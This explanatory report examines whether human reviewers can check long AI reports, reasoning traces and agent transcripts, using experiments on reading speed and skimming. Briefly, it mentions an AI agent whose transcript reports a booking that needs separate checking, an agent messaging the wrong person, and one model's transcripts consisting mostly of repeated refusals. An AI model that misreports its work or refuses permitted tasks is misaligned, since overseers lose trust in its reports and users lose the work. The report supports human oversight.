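# How much of a long AI output a human reviewer can check: reading speed, skimming and the design of review

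## What a reviewer is asked to do, and how long the texts are

Organisations that use AI systems to write reports, software and analyses usually keep a person responsible for the result. This person, the "human in the loop", reads the output and decides whether to accept it, correct it or send it back. AI systems can now write in minutes a text that takes a person hours to read. How much of a long AI output can a reviewer check, and does reading speed set the limit?

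Tate and Yang wrote *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (2026) after a panel discussion with industry in New Zealand. They say an employee with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, while the expert who has to approve it spends hours reading and correcting it. They estimate that the writer of a draft used to do about 80 percent of the total work and the reviewer 20 percent, and that these shares have now swapped. Some reviewers cope by approving work they haven't fully checked. The figures are rough and Tate and Yang cite no timings, but simple arithmetic also suggests that reviewing such a report takes longer than producing it.

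Suppose a manager receives a 12,000-word AI report recommending a change of supplier and has half an hour before she must approve it. Adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute (wpm), as Brysbaert found in *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), so reading the report once would take her about 50 minutes. In half an hour she can read about 7,100 words, or about 60 percent of it. She could get through the whole report in that time at 400 wpm, but wpm only counts the words her eyes pass over, whether or not she understands them.

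### Four things a reviewer might want to know

Whether half an hour is enough depends on what the manager wants to find out. The headings and the opening page may be enough to show her what the report is about. Finding out which claims it contains takes more reading, because she has to reach and understand each one, such as a sentence somewhere in the middle stating that the present supplier delivered late in four of the last twelve months. Both tasks are matters of comprehension, or knowing what a text says, which psychologists usually measure by asking questions after the reading.

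She may also want to know whether the claims agree with each other. If page 3 gives the saving as 12 percent and page 30 gives it as 21 percent, she can find the conflict from the report alone, provided she reads both pages and remembers the first figure when she reaches the second. Psychologists call it comprehension monitoring when a reader notices that something does not fit with the rest of the text or with what the reader already knows.

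The report could be consistent and still be wrong, because the supplier could have delivered on time every month. The manager needs the delivery records to find out. Verification means establishing whether a text is correct by checking it against evidence, reasoning or a test, and it can take a long time even when the text is short.

Reviewers also differ in how they read a text. Close reading means reading every sentence slowly enough to go back over it. Skimming means going through the whole text faster than one can read it, skipping parts, to get the main points. A skimmer may roughly understand the report's argument but miss the false delivery figure. A close reader without the records may understand that figure and approve it anyway. In both cases the reviewer accepts an output that is wrong, which is called a false approval.

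### Reports

The longest AI reports tend to come from "deep research" products, in which a model searches the web, reads what it finds and writes up the results. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of 101 research tasks, deep research reports averaged 6,270 words from ChatGPT, 7,519 from Gemini and 1,829 from Perplexity. The longest ChatGPT report was 18,824 words. The manager's 12,000 words are well above all three averages, but within the range of what ChatGPT and Gemini produce.

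Report length also varies by product. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which used reports collected during 2025, found that most systems averaged more than 10,000 characters (roughly 1,700 English words) and a few averaged several tens of thousands of characters. Newer models do not necessarily write longer reports. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of research agents on professional topics, Qwen3.8 Max averaged 2,252 words and MiniMax M3 averaged 1,900.

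A reviewer could ask for a shorter report, which is easier to read but leaves out some of what the reader needs. *DRBench Pro* tested this on 24 cases, with a target of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max kept to the target almost exactly, and its score for covering the required knowledge fell from 49.1 to 43.3 percent. MiniMax M3 exceeded the target by about 150 words, and its score fell from 45.1 to 41.9 percent. Someone who sees only the short version may not know what is missing.

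Word counts also understate the work of verification, which grows with the number of claims. *MiroEval* (Ye, Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) broke reports from research agents into separate factual statements and had AI models check them. Over 70 text-only tasks, OpenAI's Deep Research made 3,335 statements that the checker marked right, 170 that it marked wrong and 496 that it could not verify. On average, each report had about 57 statements, of which the checker marked two or three wrong and could not verify seven. Deep Research had the highest share of statements marked right of any system tested. A manager who spent her whole half hour checking 57 statements, and no time reading, would have 31 seconds for each.

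### Reasoning traces

Many current models write at length before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The programmer Armin Ronacher pointed out in an August 2026 blog post that the trace is ordinary text, and that special markers separate it from the final answer. In the trace, a model may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. The trace appeals to reviewers because it may show how the model reached a conclusion.

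Developers measure traces in tokens, the units in which models read and write. In ordinary English prose, a token is about three quarters of a word. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide covering models up to GPT-5.5, a trace may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined when they start experimenting. The trace can be much longer than the answer. In a sample usage record in the guide, reasoning accounts for 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens.

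However, customers of the leading commercial developers mostly cannot read these traces. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which customers receive only the final output unless they switch on "thought summaries". Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent page for its Claude models, states that a different model from the one that did the reasoning writes the summary, and that no setting returns the original. On the newest models, even the summary is off by default.

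Someone who reads a summary is checking one model's account of another model's reasoning. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, which may be all that a developer debugging an application needs. But if the summary leaves out a wrong step in the original, a reviewer can't find it by reading the summary, however carefully. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens, so a customer can at least see how long the original reasoning was. People can run open models such as GPT-OSS on their own machines and read the full trace, but they then have to deal with its length.

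### Agent transcripts

An AI agent works in a loop: it calls a tool, such as a web search or a command line, receives the result and then chooses its next action. An agent transcript is the full record of its messages, tool calls and results on a task. Developers also call this a "trace" or "trajectory", so it can be confused with the reasoning trace. A transcript may include the model's reasoning, but tool results often make up much of it.

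The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) describes a set of 6,390 transcripts. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, produced them by running nine models ten times each on 71 cybersecurity tasks. The models were released between February 2024 and May 2025. Many of the transcripts exceeded 10,000 words, and most contained between 100 and 800 messages.

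Several papers give lengths for more recent agents. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports the shortest, a median of 36,000 tokens per run for smaller open models. In *Interlock* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, the median was 74,385 tokens and one run in twenty exceeded 171,000. *IdeaTrail* (2026) contains 1,170 transcripts of agents developing scientific ideas. All but 17 are longer than 64,000 tokens, and the longest has 255,865. Lengths will probably keep rising, at least in some fields. The AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular found that, since November 2025, leading models have been able to make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cybersecurity tasks.

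Some reported token counts are much larger, but they overstate how much a reviewer has to read. The median run in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, used 7.6 million tokens, but text written by the model made up only about 0.5 percent of the total. Most of the rest was repetition, because the software around the model sends the earlier conversation back to it at every step. Even in the clean transcripts of *IdeaTrail*, about a third of the tokens belong to the file format rather than to the messages.

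The important parts of a transcript may also be a small fraction of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an example run of 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of the actions changed anything in the outside world, one by renaming an account and the other by sending a message to the wrong person. A reviewer who knew where to look could find both almost at once, but one who started at the top might run out of time before reaching either. In a more extreme case, the AI Security Institute found that about 30 percent of one model's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and that nearly all of the model's messages in them were variants of the same refusal.

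A transcript also does not always contain what a reviewer needs for verification. In a January 2026 engineering article, Anthropic gave the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its transcript by saying it has booked the flight. A quick look at the airline's database would be a better check that the reservation exists than an hour spent reading the transcript. When Ye and colleagues scored how well the content of research reports could be traced back to the agent's recorded searches and analysis, the best system got 63.3 out of 100 and most got less than 55. A reviewer may therefore not find the origin of a report's claim in the transcript.

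### From tokens to hours

The time for one pass through a text is the number of tokens, multiplied by the words per token and divided by the reading rate. For 100,000 tokens of ordinary prose:

100,000 × 0.75 = 75,000 words

75,000 ÷ 238 = 315 minutes, or 5¼ hours

The same text takes about 3 hours at 400 wpm and about 2 hours at 600 wpm. The table applies these speeds to the lengths above, using the actual word count for the Gemini report and treating the traces and transcripts as if they were all prose.

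| Text | Words | At 238 wpm | At 400 wpm | At 600 wpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Gemini report in *ResearchRubrics* | 7,519 | 32 min | 19 min | 13 min |
| The manager's report | 12,000 | 50 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| Reasoning trace of 25,000 tokens | 18,750 | 1 h 19 min | 47 min | 31 min |
| Median run in *Latent Programming Horizons* | 27,000 | 1 h 53 min | 1 h 8 min | 45 min |
| Median run in *Interlock* | 55,800 | 3 h 54 min | 2 h 19 min | 1 h 33 min |
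| Longest transcript in *IdeaTrail* | 191,900 | 13 h 26 min | 8 h | 5 h 20 min |

These times cover reading the text once, without going back, taking notes or looking anything up. The three-quarters rule is approximate. The ChatGPT and Gemini reports in *ResearchRubrics* contain about 0.62 words per token, presumably because links, tables and formatting use tokens without adding words. At that ratio, 100,000 tokens take about 4 hours and 20 minutes to read at the average rate.

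The usual conversion from tokens to words doesn't hold for code and mathematics. Variable names, brackets and indentation all use tokens, so 100,000 tokens of code contain far fewer than 75,000 words. The lower word count doesn't make the code quicker to review, because one wrong character in a condition can change what a program does. Similarly, a line of a proof that takes a second to read can take an afternoon to check. Logs and file listings are often quicker to review, since a reviewer can safely skip hundreds of lines. The hours in the table are therefore only a rough guide to the size of the job when a transcript mixes all of these.

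### Which limit comes first

Reading speed clearly limits coverage, the share of a text that a reviewer reads at a stated depth, but it is less clear whether it limits what a review can establish. Even if the manager gets her 50 minutes and reads every word, she may not notice that the savings on pages 3 and 30 disagree. The limit is then her detection rate, the share of errors she notices in the text she has read. If she notices everything but has no access to the delivery records, more reading time would not help her. Faster reading or shorter reports could do a good deal to prevent false approvals if reading time is usually the first limit a reviewer reaches, but would do little if detection or access to records usually comes first.

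## Experiments on reading speed: where comprehension falls

The manager with the 12,000-word report could finish it in half an hour by reading at 400 wpm, but she might not understand it at that speed. Psychologists have timed readers for more than a century, and many have also tested how much people understand at different speeds. Their results cover comprehension but not verification.

### The figure of 400 to 500 wpm

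A common rule of thumb is that comprehension drops sharply once people read faster than 400 to 500 words per minute. An online encyclopaedia article on speed reading attributes this rule to eye-tracking and brain-imaging studies, and cites a 2001 review of research on how to teach reading. An editor has tagged the sentence "failed verification", which means they looked in the cited source and did not find the claim there. The rule might still be right, but the citation doesn't support it.

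Older writing on reading contains similar numbers, and the rule may have grown out of them. Brysbaert recounts that the education researcher Ronald Carver compared readers to drivers changing gear, with normal reading at 300 wpm, skimming at 450 and scanning for a particular word at 650. Another reading researcher, Tinker, wrote in 1958 that "even with easy material, 500 wpm is very fast reading". None of these figures is a speed at which comprehension suddenly drops.

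### Why reading takes the time it does

A reader's eyes do not glide along a line. They stop, take in a few letters, and jump to the next place. Each stop, called a fixation, lasts about a fifth to a quarter of a second, and the reader sees only seven or eight letters clearly during it. The psychologist Mark Seidenberg used these figures for a rough estimate of reading speed, which Brysbaert reproduces:

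4 fixations per second × 60 = 240 fixations per minute

240 × 7 letters = 1,680 letters per minute

1,680 ÷ 6 (five letters and a space per word) = 280 wpm

The measured averages are slightly lower. Brysbaert estimates an average of 238 wpm for non-fiction, based on 190 studies with 18,573 participants, with most adults reading between 175 and 300 wpm. He estimates 260 wpm for fiction, based on 48 regular readers who timed themselves on their next book. He attributes the difference to word length, since English words average 4.6 letters in non-fiction and 4.2 in fiction.

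A reader can read faster than these averages by making shorter stops, skipping more words or going back less often. Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016), in *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, reviewed the research on speed reading and concluded that people who read faster understand less. They thought it unlikely that anyone could go from 250 wpm to 500 or 750 and still understand a text as well. They accepted skimming for readers who need only moderate comprehension.

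Schwalm (2025), in *Is there a Speed-Accuracy Trade-off in Reading?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Wuppertal, sets out their explanation before challenging it. A hurried reader may not fully recognise each word. She also has less time to fit the words into a sentence and the sentence into what came before, which may be more than her mind can handle at once. Many people hear a text in their heads as they read, which seems to help them follow it, and speed leaves less room for this inner speech. Fast readers also reread less. When the manager reads that the present supplier delivered late in four of the last twelve months, she may need to look back to see which supplier "present" refers to, and at high speed she is more likely to carry on without knowing.

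Some speed-reading apps flash the words of a text one after another at the same spot on the screen, so that readers can keep their eyes still. This would let people read much faster if eye movements were the main limit on reading speed. Over short passages, readers can reach high speeds this way. Brysbaert describes a 1992 experiment in which Rubin and Turano gave people paragraphs of 95 to 125 words and raised the speed for as long as the readers could answer three of four questions. The median reader reached 790 wpm when the paragraph was laid out normally. When the words appeared one at a time, six of nine readers reached 1,652 wpm, the fastest the equipment allowed.

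The advantage disappears over longer texts. In 2015 Benedetto and colleagues had people read the first chapter of an Orwell novel for more than 20 minutes, shown one word at a time, with a button to pause. These readers averaged only about 200 wpm, about the same as people reading a printed copy, and scored lower on the comprehension test. Brysbaert's explanation is that very high speeds depend on short-term memory, which can hold a sentence or a small paragraph but soon fills up. If so, readers can't sustain those speeds through a 12,000-word report.

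### What Carver measured

In a 1982 experiment described by Brysbaert, Carver presented 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 wpm, some as text and some as recorded speech. Participants then judged whether certain cues were related to the passage and estimated how much of it they had understood. Understanding dropped as the speed went up, in much the same way for reading and listening.

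Carver then multiplied the share of a passage that people understood by the speed at which they received it, which gave the amount understood per minute. This was highest at 300 wpm, which he considered the ideal reading rate. Comprehension can start to fall before that peak. Suppose a reader understands 80 percent of a text at 200 wpm and 60 percent at 300 wpm. She understands the equivalent of 160 words a minute at the lower speed and 180 at the higher one, so 300 wpm scores better on Carver's measure, although she misses twice as much of the text. That may suit a student with a lot of background reading, but it is a poor choice for a manager who has to sign off on the whole report.

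### Pacing native readers line by line

To measure how reading speed affects comprehension, researchers have to control the speed. If they ask people to read faster, each person decides how much to speed up, and some switch to skimming. If they flash one word at a time, readers can't look back. Schwalm developed a method that avoids both problems. Her readers saw a whole paragraph in grey with one line in black, and the black line moved down the paragraph at a set speed. They could move their eyes freely, including backwards, as long as they kept up.

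For the first experiment, Schwalm recruited 46 native English speakers at McMaster University in Canada. She excluded four who had scored below 30 percent when reading at their own pace, because guessing alone would give about 25 percent. The remaining 42 read twelve personal stories of 427 to 671 words, written for about an eleven-year-old's reading level. Each story was followed by six multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some questions asked for a detail, some required combining several pieces of information, and others asked what the story implied.

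Everyone first read two stories at their own pace, which averaged 273 wpm. They then read ten stories with the moving line, two at each of five speeds, in random order. A programming error set one of the speeds to 350 wpm instead of the intended 315. The table gives the average scores from this experiment and from a second one with second-language readers.

| Speed | Native readers | Second-language readers |
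|---|---|---|
| Own pace | 56% | 60% |
| 180 wpm | not tested | 46% |
| 225 wpm | 58% | 46% |
| 270 wpm | 56% | 43% |
| 350 wpm | 58% | 40% |
| 360 wpm | 57% | 36% |
| 405 wpm | 49% | not tested |

The native readers scored as well at 360 wpm as at their own pace. Their scores fell only at 405 wpm, a statistically significant drop from 360 wpm. *Testing the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off in Reading* (Schwalm, Radach and Kuperman, 2026), the journal version of this experiment, reaches the same conclusion.

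Because readers can guess, the eight-point drop understates how much comprehension they lost. If they pick one of the four answers at random whenever they do not know the right one, a score of 57 percent means they knew about 43 percent of the answers, and 49 percent means they knew 32 percent. On that assumption, readers lost a quarter of what they had understood by going 45 wpm faster. The amount they understood per minute, which is Carver's measure, also fell, from the equivalent of 154 words to 130.

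Schwalm tested nothing faster than 405 wpm, so this result cannot confirm the rule about 400 to 500 wpm. Above 405 wpm, comprehension might collapse, decline gently or level off. Her data also cannot rule out small losses at lower speeds. She chose her sample size to detect a loss of one question in twelve, or about eight percentage points. Each score in the table for native readers is based on 504 answers, and by a simple calculation the difference between two scores is uncertain by about six points either way. She could easily have missed a real loss of three or four points at 350 wpm.

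The averages also combine students whose normal reading speeds differed widely. At their own pace, the slowest read at 128 wpm and the fastest at 467, so 405 wpm was more than three times the slowest reader's normal pace but below the fastest reader's. Naturally fast readers lost less comprehension at the top speed.

Schwalm also tracked the readers' eyes and found that they looked directly at fewer words as the speed rose: 65 percent at their own pace, 54 percent at 360 wpm and 43 percent at 405. They may still have read some of the words they skipped, because people can often recognise a short or predictable word while looking at the one beside it. Their first look at a word lasted about 210 milliseconds at their own pace and almost as long at the highest speed. The total time they spent on a word, including later looks, fell more, from 300 milliseconds to 223. They still looked longer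 at uncommon words than at common ones.

The students seem to have recognised words much as before and saved most of their time by skipping more and rereading less. This was enough, up to a point, to answer general questions about a simple story. It may work less well for a contract or a safety analysis, where a reader often has to return to an earlier condition to check whether a later sentence is consistent with it. In a third experiment, Schwalm found that hurried readers spent less time going back over words that did not make sense.

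### Second-language readers

The second experiment used the same stories and questions with 36 students at the same university who had grown up with another language. They scored 60 percent when reading at their own pace, which averaged 197 wpm, slightly more than the native readers. With the moving line, they scored 46 percent at 180 wpm and 36 percent at 360 wpm.

Most of the loss therefore appeared at a speed below their own average, so speed alone can't explain it. Schwalm suggests that following the black line acted as a second task, and that people reading in a foreign language had little attention to spare for it. Tiredness may also have contributed, since they always read the two stories at their own pace first. The paced conditions allow a cleaner comparison. Across them, scores fell by ten points as the speed doubled from 180 to 360 wpm, without a flat stretch like the one among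 native readers. The fall was slightly uneven, with a four-point difference between 350 and 360 wpm that is more likely to be chance than an effect of ten extra words a minute.

Students who were quicker at reading aloud lists of English words and invented words kept more of their comprehension when the line was moving. Their normal reading speed made no clear difference. Schwalm's explanation is that readers who recognise words with little effort have more capacity left to work out what the sentences mean together. The 360 wpm figure may therefore not apply to staff who review English reports in their second language.

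Schwalm argues that if the moving line distracted native readers too, they might have coped with even higher speeds on an ordinary page. Her first experiment would then underestimate them. But the line could also have helped them by keeping their attention on the text. An experiment would have to separate the two effects to settle this.

### A steady cost or a reserve

Schwalm argues that native readers normally read more slowly than they could, at a pace that comfortably balances effort and understanding. In her view, they can draw on a reserve when they need to, so comprehension holds steady as speed increases up to some threshold, then declines. She interprets Rayner and colleagues as holding that people have no spare capacity at their natural pace, so any increase in speed should reduce comprehension.

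Brysbaert quotes the eye-movement researcher Guy Buswell, who wrote in 1959 that college students could be pushed to read 100 to 300 wpm faster than their normal rate with no break in tested comprehension. Schwalm also cites a listening study by Kuperman and colleagues, in which 165 adults heard recordings of the same kind of stories that she used, sped up to various degrees. Comprehension stayed stable up to 315 wpm, about twice the speed of ordinary speech. In a 1999 study by Walczyk and colleagues, readers under mild time pressure understood more than readers who set their own pace.

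Wandering attention could explain such a reserve. In a 2013 study that Brysbaert describes, Feng and colleagues interrupted people who were reading one sentence at a time and asked whether they had been thinking about something else. The readers said yes for 36 percent of the sentences in easy texts and 42 percent in difficult ones. When their minds had wandered, they spent almost a second longer on a sentence and were less likely to answer a question about it correctly. If a faster pace keeps people's minds on the text, some of the time it saves is time they would have spent thinking about something else.

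There is also good evidence on the other side. Carver found that comprehension fell as speed rose, and Schwalm's own second-language readers showed no reserve at all. Her test was also fairly coarse. Guessing would score 25 percent and native readers scored 56 percent when reading normally, so the test had only 31 points in which to measure what they understood.

The two positions disagree only about speed increases of perhaps a tenth to a half. Rayner and colleagues were mainly concerned with claims that people can double or triple their reading speed. For Schwalm's native readers, doubling would have meant about 546 wpm, far faster than anything she tested. The highest speed at which they showed no loss, 360 wpm, was 32 percent above their average.

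Within that range, Schwalm puts the reserve at up to about 150 percent of a reader's natural speed, based partly on her third experiment. Her first experiment supports at most about 130 percent, and only for native readers with easy texts. Comprehension in that experiment fell at 405 wpm, which is 148 percent of the group's average natural speed, so 150 percent is too high for the typical reader there.

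### What training adds

Speed-reading courses promise to increase reading speed by much more than 30 percent. They usually teach people to take in several words at a time, silence their inner voice and avoid rereading. Schwalm cites a 2018 study by Collins and Daniel in which people read much faster after such training but understood significantly less.

Smaller gains in speed seem possible. Klimovich and colleagues compared three groups: one trained with a speed-reading app, one taught to observe and adjust how they read, and one given no training. Both trained groups became about 20 percent faster with no measurable loss of comprehension. Because the second group did as well as the first without the app's exercises, the researchers attributed the gains to better use of attention and greater awareness of reading strategies, including less unnecessary rereading. Schwalm notes that her untrained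 readers reached similar speeds by following a moving line. Much of the gain from a course may therefore be speed that readers could already reach without it.

A 20 percent gain would raise the manager's speed from 238 to about 286 wpm and cut the time for the report from 50 minutes to 42. That is a useful gain, but the report would still take more than half an hour. Rayner and colleagues recommend the slower route of practising reading and building a larger vocabulary, because reading speed depends mainly on skill with language.

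### Limits on time instead of speed

A reviewer at work has a deadline and decides how to use the time before it, rather than keeping pace with a black line moving down the page. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this. They gave people 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read each of several short texts. After each text, people did a brief arithmetic task, then recalled what they had read and answered five multiple-choice questions. The analysis covers 32 readers.

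The readers answered 59 percent of the questions correctly with 30 seconds and 83 percent with 90 seconds. Their free recall improved less, from 44 to 52 percent. Yet they averaged only 192 wpm under the shortest time limit and 166 under the longest, both well below the speed at which Schwalm's native readers began to lose comprehension.

The difference probably came from how much text participants covered and how often they went back. At 192 wpm, a person can read about 96 words in 30 seconds, while at 166 wpm they can read about 250 in 90 seconds. Some people in the shortest condition may therefore not have reached the end of the text. Those with more time also skipped fewer words and returned to earlier ones almost twice as often. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it shows that comprehension under a deadline can suffer badly even at ordinary reading speeds. Participants read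 only a little faster when they had a third of the time, so a manager with half an hour for a 50-minute report may not speed up enough to finish it either.

### From easy stories to technical reports

Almost all of these experiments used short, simple texts, and most of the readers were students. The AI outputs that need review are often long and dense. None of the experiments measured how comprehension changes with reading speed in a technical report, so any figure for that kind of text is an extrapolation.

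Text difficulty clearly affects the natural pace. In a 1978 experiment by Britton and colleagues, people read easy passages at 262 wpm and difficult ones at 182. Brysbaert found that word length predicts much of this difference, and proposes a simple correction for English:

expected speed = 238 × 4.6 ÷ average word length in letters

The hardest passages in the 1978 experiment averaged 5.4 letters per word, which gives an expected speed of 203 wpm, somewhat above the 182 wpm that readers reached. Schwalm's stories averaged 4.1 letters per word, which gives an expected 267 wpm, close to the 273 wpm she measured.

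One way to apply her result to harder texts is to assume that native readers can go about a third above their natural pace on any text. On passages as hard as Britton's, they could then read at roughly 240 to 270 wpm before comprehension fell, instead of 360. If the manager's report is equally hard, reading it once at those speeds would take her 44 to 50 minutes. To finish in half an hour, she would need to read at 400 wpm, about twice her natural pace for such a text. Rayner and colleagues considered an increase of that size unlikely to leave comprehension intact, and neither of Schwalm's first two experiments gives any reason to disagree.

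Even the estimate of 240 to 270 wpm may be too high for difficult text. Schwalm's readers kept up largely by rereading less, and people normally reread more when a text is difficult. Her second-language readers, who had to work harder to recognise each word, lost comprehension much earlier than the native speakers. Unfamiliar terms and long sentences may affect a native reader in a similar way. But a specialist reading a report in her own field knows the terms and can anticipate much of the argument, so she may be able to speed up more than a student could before her comprehension falls. We can't tell from the experiments how these effects balance for a particular reviewer.

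The scores at natural speed may matter more to a reviewer than the threshold. Schwalm's native readers could take as long as they wanted over the first two stories and still got 44 percent of the questions wrong. Kuperman and colleagues' readers got about a third wrong on the same stories and questions. The readers were university students in a laboratory, reading simple stories of about 600 words and knowing that questions would follow. There is no reason to think that people do better deep into a long procurement report.

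A test of this kind partly measures memory, but a reviewer can keep the report open and look things up. People can also choose to read more carefully. In a 2018 experiment by Strukelj and Niehorster, which Schwalm cites, readers told to read thoroughly slowed down and scored higher than those reading normally. However, while the manager can return to a figure she remembers and doubts, nothing prompts her to return to a sentence she read without taking in.

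## Experiments on skimming: what is kept and what is lost

The manager with half an hour for a 12,000-word report could read at her normal pace and get about 60 percent of the way through, or she could skim the whole report. Skimming is better if readers can tell which parts matter and spend their time there. For many years, psychologists found little evidence that they can. Masson reported in 1982 that faster readers lost important and unimportant information about equally, and several later studies had similar results.

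In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) suggested two reasons why those studies might have missed a real benefit. Most of the texts were short and had little structure, so skimmers had few clues about what to skip. Readers also started with higher scores on important information than on details, which made it hard to tell whether equal drops in score meant equal losses. Duggan and Payne therefore used longer articles and a different comparison.

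### Skimming an article or reading half of it

Duggan and Payne adapted two *Scientific American* articles, one on hypnosis (3,134 words) and one on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, or ADHD (3,252 words). They divided each article into 11 pages and gave every page a heading. In the first experiment, 32 students at the University of Manchester had a little over five minutes for each article, so they would have had to read at 600 words per minute to finish it.

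Each student skimmed one article and read half of the other. For the skimmed article, they could open any page and were told to use their time in whatever way would help most on a later test. For the other article, they could open only the first half or only the second, and were told to read it straight through at their normal speed. They did not have to finish. At the average speed of 238 wpm, they would have read about 1,250 words, or 40 percent of the article.

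Nobody read a whole article at normal speed, which would have taken 13 or 14 minutes. The experiment therefore compares two ways of reading with too little time. It does not measure how much the manager would lose by skimming the report for half an hour instead of reading all of it in 50 minutes.

After each article, the students judged 54 statements, half of them true and half false. There were three types:

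- important statements, which other students had rated as central to the article's general meaning;
- unimportant statements, which they had rated lower;
- inferences, which followed from specific information in the article but did not appear in it.

Duggan and Payne made the false statements by changing the meaning of true ones. For example, readers could infer from the ADHD article that environment alone does not explain why identical twins so often share the condition, and the false version was that environment alone does explain it. Students pressed "True" if a statement was in the article or consistent with it. The statements covered the whole article, so students who read only half of it had to guess about the pages they had not seen.

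### Telling true statements from false ones

The number of true statements that a person accepts is not a good measure of what they know, because someone who presses "True" every time will accept them all. Psychologists also look at how many false statements the person accepts. They combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(share of true statements accepted) − z(share of false statements accepted)

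Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Someone who accepts true and false statements equally often has a d′ of 0. A person with no bias towards either answer would get about 69 percent of the statements right with a d′ of 1, and about 84 percent with a d′ of 2.

When skimming, students accepted 83 percent of the true important statements and 28 percent of the false ones. Those averages give a d′ of 0.95 − (−0.58), or about 1.5. Duggan and Payne report 1.67 because they calculated d′ for each student and then averaged the values. The table shows their results for all three types of statement.

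| Statements | True ones accepted: skimming | True ones accepted: half-reading | False ones accepted: skimming | False ones accepted: half-reading | d′: skimming | d′: half-reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 83% | 67% | 28% | 29% | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| Unimportant | 70% | 61% | 40% | 32% | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Inferences | 77% | 68% | 31% | 27% | 1.38 | 1.21 |

Skimming clearly helped with the important statements. Students got about 78 percent of them right after skimming and 69 percent after reading half the article. The differences in d′ for unimportant statements and inferences were small enough to be due to chance. Students got about 65 percent of the unimportant statements right in both conditions, even though they had gone through most of the article when skimming and had left more than half of it unread in the other condition.

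Skimming also made students more likely to answer "True", whether or not the statement was true. Psychologists call this tendency response bias and measure it separately from sensitivity. It explains why skimmers accepted 40 percent of the false unimportant statements and half-readers only 32 percent, although their sensitivity was almost the same. Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers may think they have understood more than they have. Alternatively, half-readers may have been more cautious about statements they didn't recognise because they knew they had not seen many of the pages. The bias appeared in only one of the three later experiments, so it may not be a general effect of skimming.

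For a reviewer, the columns for false statements matter most. Skimmers rejected important false statements about as often as half-readers did, and rejected the other two types of false statement slightly less often. Skimmers' advantage on important statements came almost entirely from recognising more of the true ones.

Even these columns do not measure how well people catch errors. Duggan and Payne put the false statements in the test, not in the articles, so a student could reject one by remembering that the article had said something different. The manager's false delivery figure is in the report itself. If she remembered the report perfectly and took this kind of test on it, she would accept the false figure and be marked correct.

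The students also tried to say which page certain sentences had come from. After skimming, they chose the right page for 22 percent of the important sentences, compared with 23 percent after reading half the article. In both conditions, their answers were off by more than two pages on average. A reviewer who skims a report to learn where everything is may have trouble finding a particular claim again, though she can search for it if she remembers the wording.

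### Choosing what to read or just spreading the time

Skimming may have helped students in the first experiment because they found and read the important passages, or because they saw a little of every part. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

The second experiment tested this with 32 new students. For the comparison, Duggan and Payne covered half of every paragraph with rows of the letter X, so that some students saw only the first halves and others only the second halves. These students could not choose what to read, but they saw text from throughout the article.

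Skimming was no longer reliably better than reading the first or second halves. For important statements, d′ was 1.42 after skimming, 1.27 after the first halves and 1.21 after the second halves. Duggan and Payne concluded that skimming may help mainly because it spreads reading across the text, and less because readers pick out what is important.

The researchers had also expected the first halves of paragraphs to be more useful than the second halves, but found no reliable difference. This may be partly because they had adjusted the halfway points so that each half contained equal numbers of important and unimportant test statements. In an ordinary article, the first half of a paragraph may contain more of the important information, so reading only first halves might work better than it did here.

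The last two experiments, again with 32 new students each, presented the articles as small websites. In experiment 3A, a home page linked to four topic pages, and each topic page linked to the other pages on that topic. Readers could move only up and down this structure, so they had to keep going back. Experiment 3B added links between the pages of a topic and from each topic to the next. The table gives the average d′ in all four experiments.

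| Experiment | Comparison | Important: skimming | Important: comparison | Unimportant: skimming | Unimportant: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half of the article | 1.67 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 2 | First half of each paragraph | 1.42 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 2 | Second half of each paragraph | 1.42 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 3A | Two of four topics, awkward links | 1.19 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
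| 3B | Two of four topics, easy links | 1.44 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

Skimming gave no advantage in Experiment 3A, but the advantage for important statements returned in 3B. Duggan and Payne conclude that skimming works only if readers can move around the text easily. This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak because the two experiments used different students, and a difference of 0.25 between the skimmers' scores could easily arise by chance with groups of this size. The more consistent finding is that skimming did not reliably improve scores on unimportant statements or inferences in any of the four experiments.

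In *Skim reading by satisficing* (2011), Duggan and Payne reanalysed the eye movements they had recorded in the second experiment. They report that skimmers did direct their attention to the most important information and that this improved their scores, so the skimmers may have been somewhat selective after all. However, the analysis used the same readers, so it does not independently confirm the earlier work.

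In 2022, Jayes, Fitzsimmons and colleagues reported a weaker effect in *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance*. They asked one group to rate the importance of each sentence in 40 short Wikipedia passages, then tracked the eyes of a different group as they read or skimmed the same passages. The second group spent longer on the sentences that the first had rated as important, but importance made less difference when they were skimming, even though some clues to it were easy to see. For example, the raters gave higher scores to sentences with links.

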